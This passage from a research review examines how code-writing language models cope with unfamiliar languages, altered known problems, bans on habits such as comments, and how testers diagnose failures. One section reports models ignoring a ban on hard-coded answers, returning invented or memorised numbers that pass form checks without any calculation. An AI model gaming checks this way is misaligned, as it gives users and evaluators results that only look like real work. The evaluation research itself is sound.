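| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
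|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70 | 80 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5 |

On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test based on real Python projects, the same six agents all scored between 73% and 80%. Their scores spanned wider ranges on two other mainstream tests, 33 and 44 points, but their average scores in the four unfamiliar languages ranged from 11% to almost 100%.

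The two best agents often wrote a Python program to generate their Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code, then tested the result and corrected the generator. Nobody had told them to do this. On one Brainfuck problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character program by hand, which failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-character output passed. In Python the agent could name memory cells and reuse working parts, whereas in raw Brainfuck it had to track the pointer's position through every edit.

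To test whether the generators explained the agents' success, Sharma and colleagues forbade them. On Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. Both agents did almost as well or only somewhat worse when they wrote their generators in JavaScript or Rust, so Python itself was not essential. The results for Whitespace and Shakespeare are less informative, because agents could often write short solutions in those languages directly.

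Weaker agents needed more than the idea behind the strategy. Sonnet 4.6 still solved only 12 Brainfuck problems when given a written description of it, but solved 64 with a small library of helper code for building generators, which contained no solved problems. With the same library, GPT-5.4 mini rose from 5 to 53, while Haiku 4.5 rose only from 4 to 7.

These results are encouraging for work in rare languages, but they do not show that the agents could override a habit, because the agents did the hard part in a language they knew well. An agent might handle ThonPy similarly, by writing ordinary Python and using a small program to convert the positions. If it could also run ThonPy code, it would see its default answers fail and could correct them. A tester who wants to measure interference should therefore decide in advance whether to allow such tools.

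### How far has the gap closed?

On some short tasks, the best models now do almost as well under altered rules as under the usual ones. In 2023, GPT-4 picked the correct program less than 4% of the time when function names were swapped. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, lost at most 3 points when operators in short programs swapped meanings. These tasks differ too much to show a precise trend, and there appear to be no published results for newer models on the function-name test or ThonPy.

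The more recent *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) gave models sets of rules in plain language and told them which of four established readings of "not" to apply. Suppose that e holds if f does not, and f holds if e does not. Whether e holds depends on the reading. There are two consistent ways to assign truth values, one with e true and one with f true. Under one reading, e holds because it is true in at least one of them. Under another, e would have to be true in both, so it does not hold. A third reading leaves e undefined, and the fourth treats the rules as a procedure, which never ends.

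Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly under all four readings. When the prompt specified no reading, the two models used a default and gave the same answer for all 120 sets of rules, but they switched from that default whenever the prompt called for something else. An older OpenAI model, o4-mini, was nearly perfect on three readings but scored 81% on the one that allows "undefined". It identified the circular part of the rules as undefined but then treated it as false.

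Three open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the reading. About half to two thirds of their wrong answers matched the answer the same model gave when no reading was specified. These matches look like habit, though many could be coincidence because each question has only two or three possible answers. The models also changed their answers in more than half of the cases where the researchers only reordered the rules, which suggests a more general weakness in reasoning.

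The perfect scores also have limits. The rule sets were all about the same size, and the four readings are textbook conventions that may have appeared in the models' training data. Choosing the right convention from several known ones is easier than treating `+` as subtraction throughout an 800-line program. On programs of that size, Gemini 2.5 Pro still lost 30 to 43 points when operators were swapped. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger and may have narrowed this gap, but nobody seems to have published a measurement. The September 2026 results clearly show that the gap remains wide for small open-weight models, even on short programs.

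## Altering a familiar problem or asking for code that breaks with habit

Testers can also keep the programming language unchanged and start from a task that models probably know. If they change one detail that matters, a model that defaults to the published solution to the original task will get it wrong. Or they can keep the task as it is and forbid a habit that models learned in training, such as commenting their code.

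### Questions too damaged to read

*LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks* (Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues, 2025) tested how readily models fall back on known solutions by damaging programming questions until people could no longer understand them. The study used 20 old questions from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and the 20 newest, published in March 2025. The old ones had been online for about ten years, so their solutions were almost certainly in the models' training data. The new ones appeared after all five models in the study had been released: Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o-mini.

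The researchers damaged each question by adding typing errors, deleting random words, or cutting off the end. They applied each type of damage at ten strengths, up to 1. A program counted as correct if it passed the two or three examples that came with the original question.

| | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on undamaged text, by model | 50–66% | 19–45% |
| Share of that accuracy lost at strength 0.3 | 5% | 49% |
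| Strength at which accuracy halves | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Correct programs above strength 0.7 | 122 of 900 | 0 of 900 |

The new questions were harder to begin with, but that does not explain why the models wrote no correct programs above strength 0.7. If they had kept the same share of their initial accuracy as on the old questions, they would have written about 65.

One question was reduced to "Given a signed 32-bit integ", and all five models solved it. The full question asks for a function that reverses the digits of an integer. Four researchers looked at samples of the damaged programming questions and reported that they could not understand any above strength 0.5. But they did not try to solve them, and a programmer who knew LeetCode well might also have recognised the integer question.

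The same thing happened outside programming. On 20 questions from MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, accuracy halved at strength 0.19, probably because the questions are much shorter. The models still answered many of them correctly at the highest strengths.

These results are good evidence that the models could recall the old solutions, but not that they ignore instructions. Nothing in the remaining text contradicted the known question, so it was reasonable for the models to guess that the damaged prompt had originally asked it.

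### Two medians or one?

Sendyka and colleagues therefore also altered a famous LeetCode question so that it asks for something else. The original gives two sorted arrays (lists of numbers) and asks for the single median of all their elements together. The altered version leaves out the word "sorted" and asks the model to "return the medians of the two arrays". All five models still wrote a program for the single median of two sorted arrays.

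Here is a program for each reading:

```python
from heapq import merge
from statistics import median

def two_medians(nums1, nums2):
    return [median(nums1), median(nums2)]

def one_median(nums1, nums2):
    both = list(merge(nums1, nums2))
    n = len(both)
    return (both[(n - 1) // 2] + both[n // 2]) / 2
```

Python's `median` sorts its input, but `merge` relies on both lists being in order already, as the fast solutions to the famous question do.

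| Input | `two_medians` | `one_median` |
|---|---|---|
| `[1, 5, 9]` and `[2, 4, 8]` | `[5, 4]` | 4.5 |
| `[9, 1, 5]` and `[2, 8, 4]` | `[5, 4]` | 6.5 |

`one_median` is wrong under either reading for the unsorted lists. It merges them into `[2, 8, 4, 9, 1, 5]` and averages the middle two numbers, 4 and 9, to get 6.5, but the median of the six numbers is 4.5.

The five-out-of-five result is striking, but flaws in the prompt make it less convincing. One sentence ends unfinished at "The overall run time complexity should be." The prompt also allows either array to be empty, as the famous question does. That makes sense for one combined median but not for two separate ones, because an empty array has no median. A careful reader could conclude that somebody had copied the famous question badly, and answer the famous question instead.

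A fairer version would finish the sentence, rule out empty arrays and specify "the median of nums1 followed by the median of nums2". Testing the two changes separately would also help. One prompt could keep the arrays sorted and require two medians, while another could drop "sorted" and require one. With the second prompt, the lists `[9, 1, 5]` and `[2, 8, 4]` would show whether a model had accounted for the missing word, since the answer should be 4.5, not 6.5.

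Another of the researchers' questions suggests that clear wording matters. It describes two sorted arrays joined end to end, gives their sizes m and n, and asks which has more elements. All the models solved it, although it also sounds like the famous question. When the researchers damaged the text, three of the five models answered with the median of two sorted arrays, and the other two wrote unrelated programs. Sendyka and colleagues conclude that the models' tendency to answer familiar questions is stronger than their ability to correct errors. That seems right for damaged text, but the models overcame this tendency when the question was readable.

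### Changing one element of a known task

Rewriting a question tests whether a model is recalling a solution only if the rewrite changes the correct answer. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Limited Reasoning Ability on Coding Problems*, Jo, Engelmann and Choi (2025) replaced words in LeetCode questions with synonyms, which leaves the old solution correct. Of 750 questions that GPT-4o had already solved, it solved 93% after one replacement and 91% after three. Jo and colleagues take this as a sign of memorisation, but some drop would be likely even with unchanged prompts, because a model whose answers vary will fail some questions it solved the first time. A synonym can also slightly change a question's meaning.

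In *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed the right answer to each task by having GPT-5 alter one element in the reference solution and then rewrite the description to match. The tasks came from MBPP+ and from BigCodeBench, a harder collection with 1,140 tasks. One task is to give the binary form of a number, and the altered version is to give the same digits in reverse. For 8, the answer changes from `1000` to `0001`. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved the original but not the altered version. Testing with 9 would not have distinguished the two versions, because `1001` is the same in reverse.

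Such a change adds little difficulty. Four Python programmers compared the versions and judged 91% of the MBPP+ pairs and 79% of the BigCodeBench pairs similarly hard, with the rest split almost evenly between easier and harder. As a control, the researchers had GPT-5 reword the original tasks without changing the requirements. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of three sizes of Qwen-2.5 solved.

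| Model | MBPP+: original | reworded | altered | BigCodeBench: original | reworded | altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 58 | 60 | 46 | 23 | 24 | 10 |
| 7B | 69 | 69 | 63 | 38 | 35 | 20 |
| 32B | 75 | 76 | 77 | 44 | 41 | 27 |

On the introductory tasks, the largest model did as well on the altered versions as on the originals. On BigCodeBench it lost 17 points, and rewording accounts for at most 3 of them. However, the reworded tasks kept their original unit tests, while the altered BigCodeBench tasks needed new ones. The scores would also drop if the new tests were stricter or checked details that the description left out.

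The kind of change also mattered. On MBPP+, the 14B model fell from 64% to 49% when the change affected a constraint, such as a bound or the step size of a loop. When the change reversed the logic, such as asking for the smallest number instead of the largest, its score rose from 72% to 81%. There were only 86 tasks with changed constraints and 68 with reversed logic, but the results fit the trouble that models had with the ends of index ranges. A changed bound may take up a single character, which makes it easier to overlook than reversed logic.

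### Did the models reuse the old solution?

A lower score on altered tasks does not show that the models returned the old solution. Zhang and colleagues try to capture this with a harmful memorization index:

index = similarity × max(0, 1 − altered accuracy / original accuracy)

Here, similarity measures how closely the model's programs for the altered tasks resemble the original solutions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The index is high only if the programs resemble the original solutions and accuracy also falls.

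The altered task differs from the original in one element, so a correct program should also resemble the old solution. High similarity is therefore not evidence of a mistake. Running each failed program on the original task's tests would be more informative, because if the program passes them, the model has solved the old task.

The weakness matters for the study's most interesting claim, that training on reference solutions increases harmful memorisation and reinforcement learning does not. For Llama-3.1-8B, the index rose from 0.07 to 0.18 after fine-tuning on solutions, but only to 0.08 after reinforcement learning. Most of the increase came from similarity, which doubled. By the published rates, the model solved 37 of the 228 altered tasks kept out of training before either method was applied, 35 after fine-tuning and 39 after reinforcement learning. Differences that small could easily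 be chance. The index also rose for two Qwen models, so fine-tuning probably does make programs look more like published solutions, but that doesn't show that it makes models ignore changes.

### Changing a problem until the old solution fails

*AlgoBench* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) made larger changes and tested newer models. Song, Cai and Zhao turned 300 problems from programming contests and similar sites into 598 variants on which the original solution should fail. They checked the new solution to each variant against a slow but reliable program on at least 1,000 small inputs.

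In one original problem, the task is to find the largest number of time intervals that do not overlap. The standard solution repeatedly picks the interval that finishes earliest among those still available. In the variant, each interval has a type, and the selection may switch type only a limited number of times. Suppose no switches are allowed and three intervals follow each other with the types red, blue and red. The standard solution picks all three, but the right answer is two, since only the red intervals can be picked together.

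The table gives the results for two recent models, each on 52 problems. Reuse is the share of wrong programs that followed the original algorithm.

| | GPT-5.4 correct | GPT-5.4 reuse | Claude Opus 4.5 correct | Claude Opus 4.5 reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 92.3% | – | 86.5% | – |
| Variants | 55.8% | 19.2% | 56.5% | 12.8% |
| Variants, told to reason first | 69.9% | 18.1% | 74.1% | 9.2% |
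| Variants, with a similar original problem in the prompt | 70.7% | 27.5% | 72.1% | 17.7% |

Both models did much worse on the variants, but their use of the old algorithm explains only a small part of the drop. About 44% of GPT-5.4's programs were wrong, and 19% of those followed the old algorithm, or roughly 8.5% of all its programs. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share of all programs was below 6%.

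Most of the drop probably comes from added difficulty. In a small pilot set, the variants raised the largest permitted input more than 6,000-fold on average. Of these variants, 36% needed a different kind of algorithm, and another 36% needed a different algorithm from the same broad family. Even a model that correctly rules out the old method may fail to find a better one.

Song and colleagues also warn that showing a model the original problem can lead it to reuse the old algorithm. But GPT-5.4 reused it in about 8% of all its programs with or without the original problem in view. The reuse column seems to support the warning, rising from 19.2% to 27.5%, because it measures reuse as a share of incorrect programs, and the model made fewer other errors when it saw the original.

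The results for older models are harder to interpret. Song and colleagues classified 400 of GPT-4o's failed programs by hand and found that 42% used the old solution, 22% were too slow and only 9% had ordinary programming mistakes. But their automatic measure of GPT-4o's reuse is 20% in one table and 40% in another, and the model's accuracy on the variants ranges from 40% to 73%. Some of these figures come from only 11 problems, on which GPT-4o did as well as on the originals.

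In one variant, the tests missed the mistake they were meant to catch. The task is to choose the items with the highest total value that fit in a bag of limited capacity. Models used a shortcut that takes the items with the most value per unit of weight first, and every sampled program passed the tests. But the shortcut does not always find the highest total. With a capacity of 4, it would take an item of weight 3 and value 7 and have no room for anything else, although two items of weight 2 and value 4 each are worth 8 together. The tests evidently included no input like this, and the researchers noticed the problem only because they also examined which algorithm each program used.

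The expected answers can also be wrong. For *AlgoSkill* (2026), a language model wrote 270 variants of known problems together with their solutions, and the researchers ran those solutions to obtain the expected outputs. If the model had solved the original problem instead of the variant, other models could pass the tests by making the same mistake. A separate brute-force program, like those used for *AlgoBench*, makes this less likely.

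### Forbidding a habit

A request for code without comments is different, because the usual program still works. If a model breaks this style instruction by adding comments, a unit test that only runs the program cannot detect it. Such a test also cannot detect a broken ban on recursion (a function calling itself), since a recursive function and a loop can return the same results. *IFEvalCode* (2025) reports that models often break such bans, as well as rules about names and layout, because these instructions often conflict with the code that models write by default.

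*Inverse IFEval* covers habits of this kind in and outside programming. It has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, in eight categories. A model may have to:

- point out that none of the options in a multiple-choice question is right
- make a given number of typing errors
- write code without comments
- give advice without lists or paragraph breaks
- answer some easy questions wrongly on purpose
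- answer a simple question that looks like a standard puzzle
- follow only the last of several instructions that replace each other
- answer from a passage that contains a false statement

The category on comments is the largest, with 198 questions, and the only one about code. The questions on standard puzzles are similar to the two-medians question. In one example, two people run the full length of a 400-metre path, one at 3 metres per second and the other at 5, and the question is how far each ran. Both ran 400 metres, though the speeds make it look as if a calculation is needed.

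The researchers chose a language model to judge the answers in each category and improved its instructions until it agreed with human experts 98% of the time, up from 88%. The table gives some of the scores, with English first and Chinese second.

| Model | All categories | Code without comments | Standard puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high reasoning setting | 76, 77 | 83, 78 | 71, 72 |
| GPT-4.1, no reasoning | 50, 47 | 83, 64 | 52, 59 |
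| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 54, 71 | 80, 83 | 40, 63 |
| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | 40, 43 | 85, 71 | 47, 58 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 49, 62 | 76, 78 | 48, 60 |
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | 30, 31 | 76, 55 | 38, 50 |

Models that reason before answering did better overall, but not on English requests for code without comments. On those requests, GPT-4.1 scored the same as o3, and the larger Qwen3 model scored slightly higher without reasoning. In Chinese, reasoning raised the two Qwen3 models' scores on code by 12 and 22 points. With 99 code questions per language, a difference of a few points could easily be chance, but a 22-point difference probably isn't. The results don't explain why the two languages differ.

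A model can score low in the code category without adding comments, because a question may set other rules too. One question asks for a command that exports a database, with no comments, no text outside the code, and every variable name made of a letter followed by a number. A simple program could check for comments alone more reliably than a judge.

The researchers also let five models answer each question 32 times and counted only the best answer. Four of them scored close to 90 or higher, which suggests that models can follow most of these instructions but do not do so reliably. But this method also gives the judge more chances to pass a bad answer by mistake. If the judge wrongly passed a random 1% of bad answers, a model that never followed an instruction would still get at least one pass in 32 attempts about 28% of the time.

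*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) measured the effect of habit on code more directly. Models followed an instruction more than 99% of the time when it matched what they usually write, but compliance was 9.3 percentage points lower when it conflicted. Instructions to use something also seemed easier to follow than instructions to avoid something. The paper suggests replacing a ban with explicit steps for the alternative, but this has not been tested.

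### Which change measures what?

These tests differ in whether the familiar answer becomes wrong and in how much difficulty the change adds.

| Change to the prompt | Is the familiar program still correct? | Added difficulty | What the result mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged text | Yes | Working out the question | Success suggests a remembered solution |
| Synonyms | Yes | Little | Sensitivity to wording |
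| One changed element | No | Little | Whether the model notices the change and adapts |
| A new algorithm needed | No | Often a lot | Mostly problem-solving ability |
| A ban on comments | It works but breaks the rule | Almost none | Habits of style |

The "both exclusive" prompt most resembles a task with one changed element. It needs no new algorithm, but the usual slice gives a wrong result. A ban on comments is even easier to satisfy, but a model that follows it may still miss a changed bound, because leaving out comments does not change the calculation.

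To isolate the effect of a remembered solution, a tester would have to combine three methods that these studies used separately: making a small change to the problem, using a reworded version of the original as a control, and counting the failures that match the old solution. The comparison of difficulty also needs people who haven't recently solved the original, since those who have may carry over the old answer too.

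## Finding out why a model failed

A failed test shows that a program is wrong, but not why the model wrote it. For an edge-case instruction there are at least six possible explanations, each with its own check:

| Explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The model fell back on the default answer | Run the default answers on the same inputs and compare the outputs |
| The wording was ambiguous | Have people solve the question |
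| The model did not register the rule | Ask a comprehension check, a much simpler question that depends on the same rule |
| The task was too hard in any form | Ask a matched version that uses the ordinary rule |
| The run was unlucky | Repeat it |
| The oracle or the output format was at fault | Read the rejected programs |

These causes can produce the same wrong answer. A model will usually write the default answer if it missed the rule, or if it interpreted the rule correctly but reverted to the common pattern while writing. An unlucky run can also produce that answer.

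### A function that returns `[7]`

Suppose a model receives the "both exclusive" prompt for the range 0 to 1, and its function returns `[7]` on the list `[7, 4, 9]`. The output fits the half-open default, `lst[0:1]`, and rules out the inclusive default, which would return `[7, 4]`.

One list is thin evidence, though. A function that returned the larger of the first two numbers would also give `[7]`. Suppose the tester runs the function on a few hundred random lists and it always agrees with `lst[0:1]`. The tester then knows what the program does, but most of the explanations are still open:

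| Explanation | Does `[7]` fit? | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Default answer | Yes | The model passes the comprehension check but keeps writing `lst[0:1]` |
| Ambiguous wording | Only weakly, because the prompt says "both" | Competent programmers also return the first element |
| Rule not registered | Yes | The model fails the comprehension check |
| Too hard in any form | Hardly, because the slice is valid Python | The model also fails the half-open version |
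| Unlucky run | Yes | Most new runs return `[]` |
| Oracle or format | Only if the software tested the wrong code | The reply contains a corrected function that the software ignored |

Reading the reply first makes sense, because it is quick and may explain the failure. Honarvar and colleagues asked models to put their code between special markers and extracted whatever was there. If a reply contains a first attempt and then a correction, this kind of software could test the wrong one. The oracle is easy to check here, because no whole number lies strictly between 0 and 1.

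The next step is to repeat the run. If nine out of ten new runs return `[]`, the model can follow the instruction and the first failure was an occasional error. If all ten return `[7]`, chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the failure.

The comprehension check distinguishes between the two remaining explanations that fit best, habit and a failure to register the rule. A suitable question is "Which positions lie between index 2 and index 5, both exclusive?", to which the right answer is 3 and 4. It serves the same purpose as the question about a single character that Wu and colleagues used for ThonPy. Asking it in a separate conversation keeps it from influencing how the model applies the rule in the original task. If the model answers "3 and 4", it can interpret the phrase correctly, so its `[7]` looks like habit, but if it answers "2, 3 and 4", it has probably missed that the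 start is excluded.

The ordinary version of the question, which asks for the elements "from index 0 to index 1, including the start but not the end", adds little in this case because the right answer is `[7]`. A better control is "from index 0 to index 0, including the start but not the end", which follows Python's convention but should return an empty list. If the model returns `[7]` here too, it has trouble with empty ranges rather than with the exclusive convention.

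The ordinary version matters more when a model may not know enough to give the unusual answer. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) tested models on factual questions with several possible meanings. It found signs that models can assume the most prominent meaning so strongly that they ignore a clarification. But the paper adds that they may not know the facts needed for the other meanings, and a wrong answer looks the same in either case.

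### Repeated mistakes

If the new runs also fail, the tester can count how often they repeat the same mistake. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) does this by giving each wrong answer an "error signature", which for mathematics problems is the final result. A wrong answer counts as a repeat if an earlier one had the same signature. For code, the signature could be the program's outputs on a fixed set of inputs.

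A consistent mistake may still have a cause other than the model. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) compared three ways of having a model solve math problems, one that reasons in words and two that use code. On every instance of one problem, all three gave roughly 162, but the expected answer was 342. The paper concludes that the model fundamentally misunderstood the problem. That may well be right, but an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key would produce the same pattern.

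Another problem in that paper, which asks how many hours a week someone spends writing letters, is easier to diagnose. One of the code-based methods answered 6 on all eight instances of the original version, while the other two methods gave the correct answer, 3, every time. Their success shows that the model could solve the problem, and that the wording and answer key were probably not the cause of the error. Similarly, a single correct solution to an edge-case question, from a person or another model, is useful evidence about why others failed.

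### When the wording or the tests are at fault

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, rewrote 1,304 programming tasks in four ambiguous ways each and kept the original tests, to measure how much ambiguous wording lowers models' scores. One rewritten task is to remove "duplicate occurrences" from a list. The tests accept only one reading, but the wording could mean keeping one copy of each number, which turns `[1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5]` into `[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]`, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which leaves `[1, 3, 5]`.

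Across six models from 2023 to early 2025, the share of correct programs fell by 7.2 percentage points on average. The models' programs also became less consistent. On the HumanEval+ tasks, the share of pairs of GPT-4's programs that passed different sets of tests rose from 14% to 28%. Disagreement between runs is therefore a reason to reread the question, but a question can be ambiguous even when the runs agree, because a model may interpret it the same way every time.

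In the study, GPT-4 lost between 27 and 32 points on BigCodeBench tasks under all four kinds of ambiguity, while no other model lost much more than 10. Four quite different changes to the wording are unlikely to have nearly the same large effect. A change in the format of GPT-4's replies could explain the drops, but someone would have to read the rejected programs to find out.

Asking a model whether a question is ambiguous is no substitute for asking people. When the models in the study flagged a task as ambiguous, they were right only about half the time. The researchers tested each ambiguous task alongside a clear version, so guessing would have been right about as often. Claude 3.5 caught nearly all the ambiguous tasks, but only because it flagged nearly every task.

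Tests can also contradict the instruction. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised collection of tasks from real software projects, includes an audit of whether the model or the task caused each failure. In one task, two of the four agent set-ups followed the instruction to use a folder's name and reported "Sample.app". They failed because the test required "Sample". The reference solution removes ".app", but the instruction doesn't include that step. Anyone who looked only at the score would conclude that these agents had not followed the specification.

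A first check is to run the reference solution through its own tests. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) did this for two widely used collections of Python problems and dropped two of 542 problems because their reference solutions failed. Passing the tests does not prove that a program is correct. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) examined cases where an AI reviewer rejected and proposed a fix for a program that the benchmark counted as correct. When the original and fixed programs gave different outputs on a valid input, the fixed program's output usually matched the written requirement.

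A tester with hundreds of rejected programs can start by grouping similar ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) distinguishes a few unusual programs failing an edge case from a large group of similar programs failing together. The large group may share a bug, or the test may have changed what the problem requires. Programs that all followed a common pattern instead of the instruction would also fail together, so the tester still has to reread the instruction to tell these cases apart.

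### What hand inspection found

*Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* shows that failures can have a mix of causes. The researchers ran six models once on each of 865 programming tasks and read the programs for the 114 tasks that every model failed. They found that models used a flawed or incomplete algorithm in 67 of these tasks, mistook the task for a different kind of problem in 45, made formatting mistakes in 42 and mishandled edge cases in 29. These counts add up to more than 114 because a task could have several causes.

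The 45 mistaken tasks come closest to default answers. One asks whether a string of square brackets contains a valid sequence with one pair nested inside another, as in `[[]]`, even if other brackets are left over. All six models treated it as the familiar exercise of checking whether brackets balance, and wrote programs that return "true" as soon as one bracket closes inside another that is still open. These programs return "true" for `[[]`, which has only one closing bracket and so cannot contain two complete pairs.

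The formatting mistakes, by contrast, are weak evidence of whether a model understood the task. In one problem the answer had to be in quotation marks, as in `"23"`, and the models left them out. If the prompt asked for the marks, omitting them is a failure to follow instructions, but much less serious than solving the wrong problem.

Each model attempted each task only once, so luck played some part in these results. On BigCodeBench-Hard, each model failed between 68% and 77% of the 148 tasks. If each model's failures had been spread randomly across the tasks, all six models would have failed about 21 of the same tasks. All six failed the same 76, so most of those tasks must have been hard or faulty in a way that affected every model.

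### A literal reading or a sensible guess?

The model that did worst on two of the study's four collections did best on the hardest one. The table shows the number of failures for three of the six models.

| Model | HumanEval (164 tasks) | MBPP (378) | LiveCodeBench (175) | BigCodeBench-Hard (148) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 | 11 | 54 | 109 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 7 | 9 | 73 | 102 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32 | 32 | 100 | 101 |

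Llama's lead on BigCodeBench-Hard is too small to establish with one run. But Llama also solved 8 of the 15 tasks that only a single model solved, while Claude solved 2. When the researchers read these programs, they found that Llama had often taken the prompt literally, whereas stronger models had added assumptions from ordinary programming practice.

In one task, the program must go through every address in a network range. The first and last addresses of a network usually have special purposes and do not belong to any one machine, so Python's networking tools can skip them. Claude Sonnet 4's program skipped them, while Llama's included them as the prompt asked and passed. This is the reverse of the "both exclusive" prompt, because here the conventional program is the one that leaves out both ends.

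One could say that Claude's program failed to follow the prompt, which asked for all the addresses. A user who needed them would get a program that silently left two out. But the program could also be a reasonable guess at what the user wanted, since few people have a use for those two addresses. The researchers lean towards the second view, and describe many prompts in this collection as too vague and their tests as too strict.

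Developers do not want purely literal models either. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, tells them to consider the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording. It notes that users may make mistakes, such as forgetting a "not". When the intention is unclear, the model should make a safe guess, state its assumptions and ask questions as appropriate.

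By this standard, the guess about network addresses is defensible if the model mentions it. The same excuse is much weaker for `[7]`, because "both exclusive" states the convention and nothing in the prompt suggests that the user wants the first element. If the model treats the wording as a typing error and returns the first element, it should explain that an empty range seemed unintended, which would show that it detected the problem. Without that explanation, there is no reason to treat the answer as a guess about what the user meant.

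A tester can probe this further by adding a sentence to the prompt, such as "A program generated these values, so apply them as written even if they look odd." If the model now returns `[]`, it may have been guessing at the user's intention before. If it still returns `[7]`, it more likely followed a common pattern or missed the rule. The check is imperfect because the added sentence also draws attention to the rule.

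Stronger models are not always less literal. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* says that model, which is far newer than Sonnet 4, interprets prompts literally, particularly at lower effort settings. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, found that thinking for longer made most models more literal about everyday sentences. For example, people usually infer from "Some boys play" that not all of them do. In 30 of 40 open models, more thinking made this kind of inference from "some" or "or" less common. Between the lowest and highest effort settings, the inference from "some" fell by 21 percentage points for GPT-5 but became more common for DeepSeek-V4. These were not programming tasks, but the results are a good reason to record the effort setting with every test.

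### Obeying an instruction and getting the right answer

So far, this report has treated a wrong output as a failure to follow the instruction. Adikari and Herath (2026) measured the correctness of outputs and adherence to instructions separately in *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks*. They gave three inexpensive models 992 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that each have one numerical answer. For each problem, the models had to write a Java method that calculated the answer, and the prompt forbade them to insert known answers directly.

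All 7,593 methods had the required name and form, but 38.4% made no attempt at the calculation, and many of these returned an invented number. GPT-5.4 mini wrote 792 methods that produced a number from the problem's position in the list without using the problem's contents. All 792 returned wrong answers but would have passed a check of the code's form.

The table compares obedience with correctness. The prompts specified either one file per hundred problems ("shared") or one file per problem ("separate"). The models ran in two coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code.

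| Model, tool and prompt | Methods that attempt the calculation | Correct answers, of all 992 problems | Correct answers, of genuine calculations that returned one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Cursor, separate | 95.3% | 7.5% | 12.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Code, separate | 83.6% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Code, shared | 81.1% | 7.7% | 9.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Cursor, shared | 71.4% | 3.6% | 8.2% |
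| GPT-5.4 mini, Cursor, separate | 58.2% | 13.3% | 14.0% |
| Gemini Flash 3, Cursor, separate | 56.0% | 24.3% | 46.4% |
| Gemini Flash 3, Cursor, shared | 40.1% | 15.5% | 40.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Cursor, shared | 13.0% | 13.3% | 90.6% |

Of the three models, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed instructions most often but was the least likely to be correct. Across the eight rows, attempting the calculation correlated strongly and negatively with getting it right (−0.91).

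Adikari and Herath warn that this correlation does not mean obedience makes a model less accurate. With the shared prompt, GPT-5.4 mini attempted only 128 problems, all among the first 200, which are much easier. With the separate prompt it attempted 577, yet it got 132 answers right both times. Its success rate fell from 90.6% to 14.0% largely because it attempted more problems it could not solve. Without the 90.6% row, the correlation weakens to −0.78. The remaining relationship mostly reflects differences between the models, since both Haiku and Gemini had their best success rate with the prompt and tool that made them most obedient. Each row also comes from a single run.

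Correct answers did not always come from following the instructions, either. When models returned a fixed number, it matched the published answer 44% of the time for the first hundred problems, but only 0.1% of the time from problem 401 onwards. The early answers are widely available online, so a model could break the rule against inserting published answers and still be right.

A tester can make the same separation for an edge-case instruction by recording which range a program used as well as what it returned. Suppose the task is to sum the even numbers "from index 1 to index 4, both exclusive" in `[6, 7, 4, 5, 9]`. The right answer is 4. A program that adds up everything in `lst[2:4]` uses the stated range but doesn't skip the odd number, so it returns 9 and fails. A program that adds up the even numbers in `lst[1:4]` uses Python's usual range instead of the stated one, but it still returns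 4 and passes because the extra element, 7, is odd.

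## What a pass shows about comprehension and reasoning

Better test inputs would reveal the error in the program that uses `lst[1:4]` and still returns 4. But a model may write a program that is correct on every input without reasoning about the instruction. To draw a conclusion about reasoning, an evaluator has to consider how else the model could have produced the program.

Honarvar and colleagues argue that the questions in a neighbourhood should be about equally easy, so a model that truly reasons should not solve most of them and fail at particular values. Written out as steps, the argument is:

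1. If a model reasons about a task, it solves every instance in the neighbourhood.
2. This model fails on some instances.
3. Therefore, this model does not reason about the task.

The conclusion follows from the two premises. But in this argument, uniform success is necessary for reasoning, not sufficient. If the second premise is instead "this model solves every instance", nothing follows about reasoning, because something else may have led to the same result. Honarvar and colleagues are fairly cautious even about failures, and say that partly solved neighbourhoods could point to gaps in a model's training data as well as flaws in its reasoning.

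### Does reasoning require success on every value?

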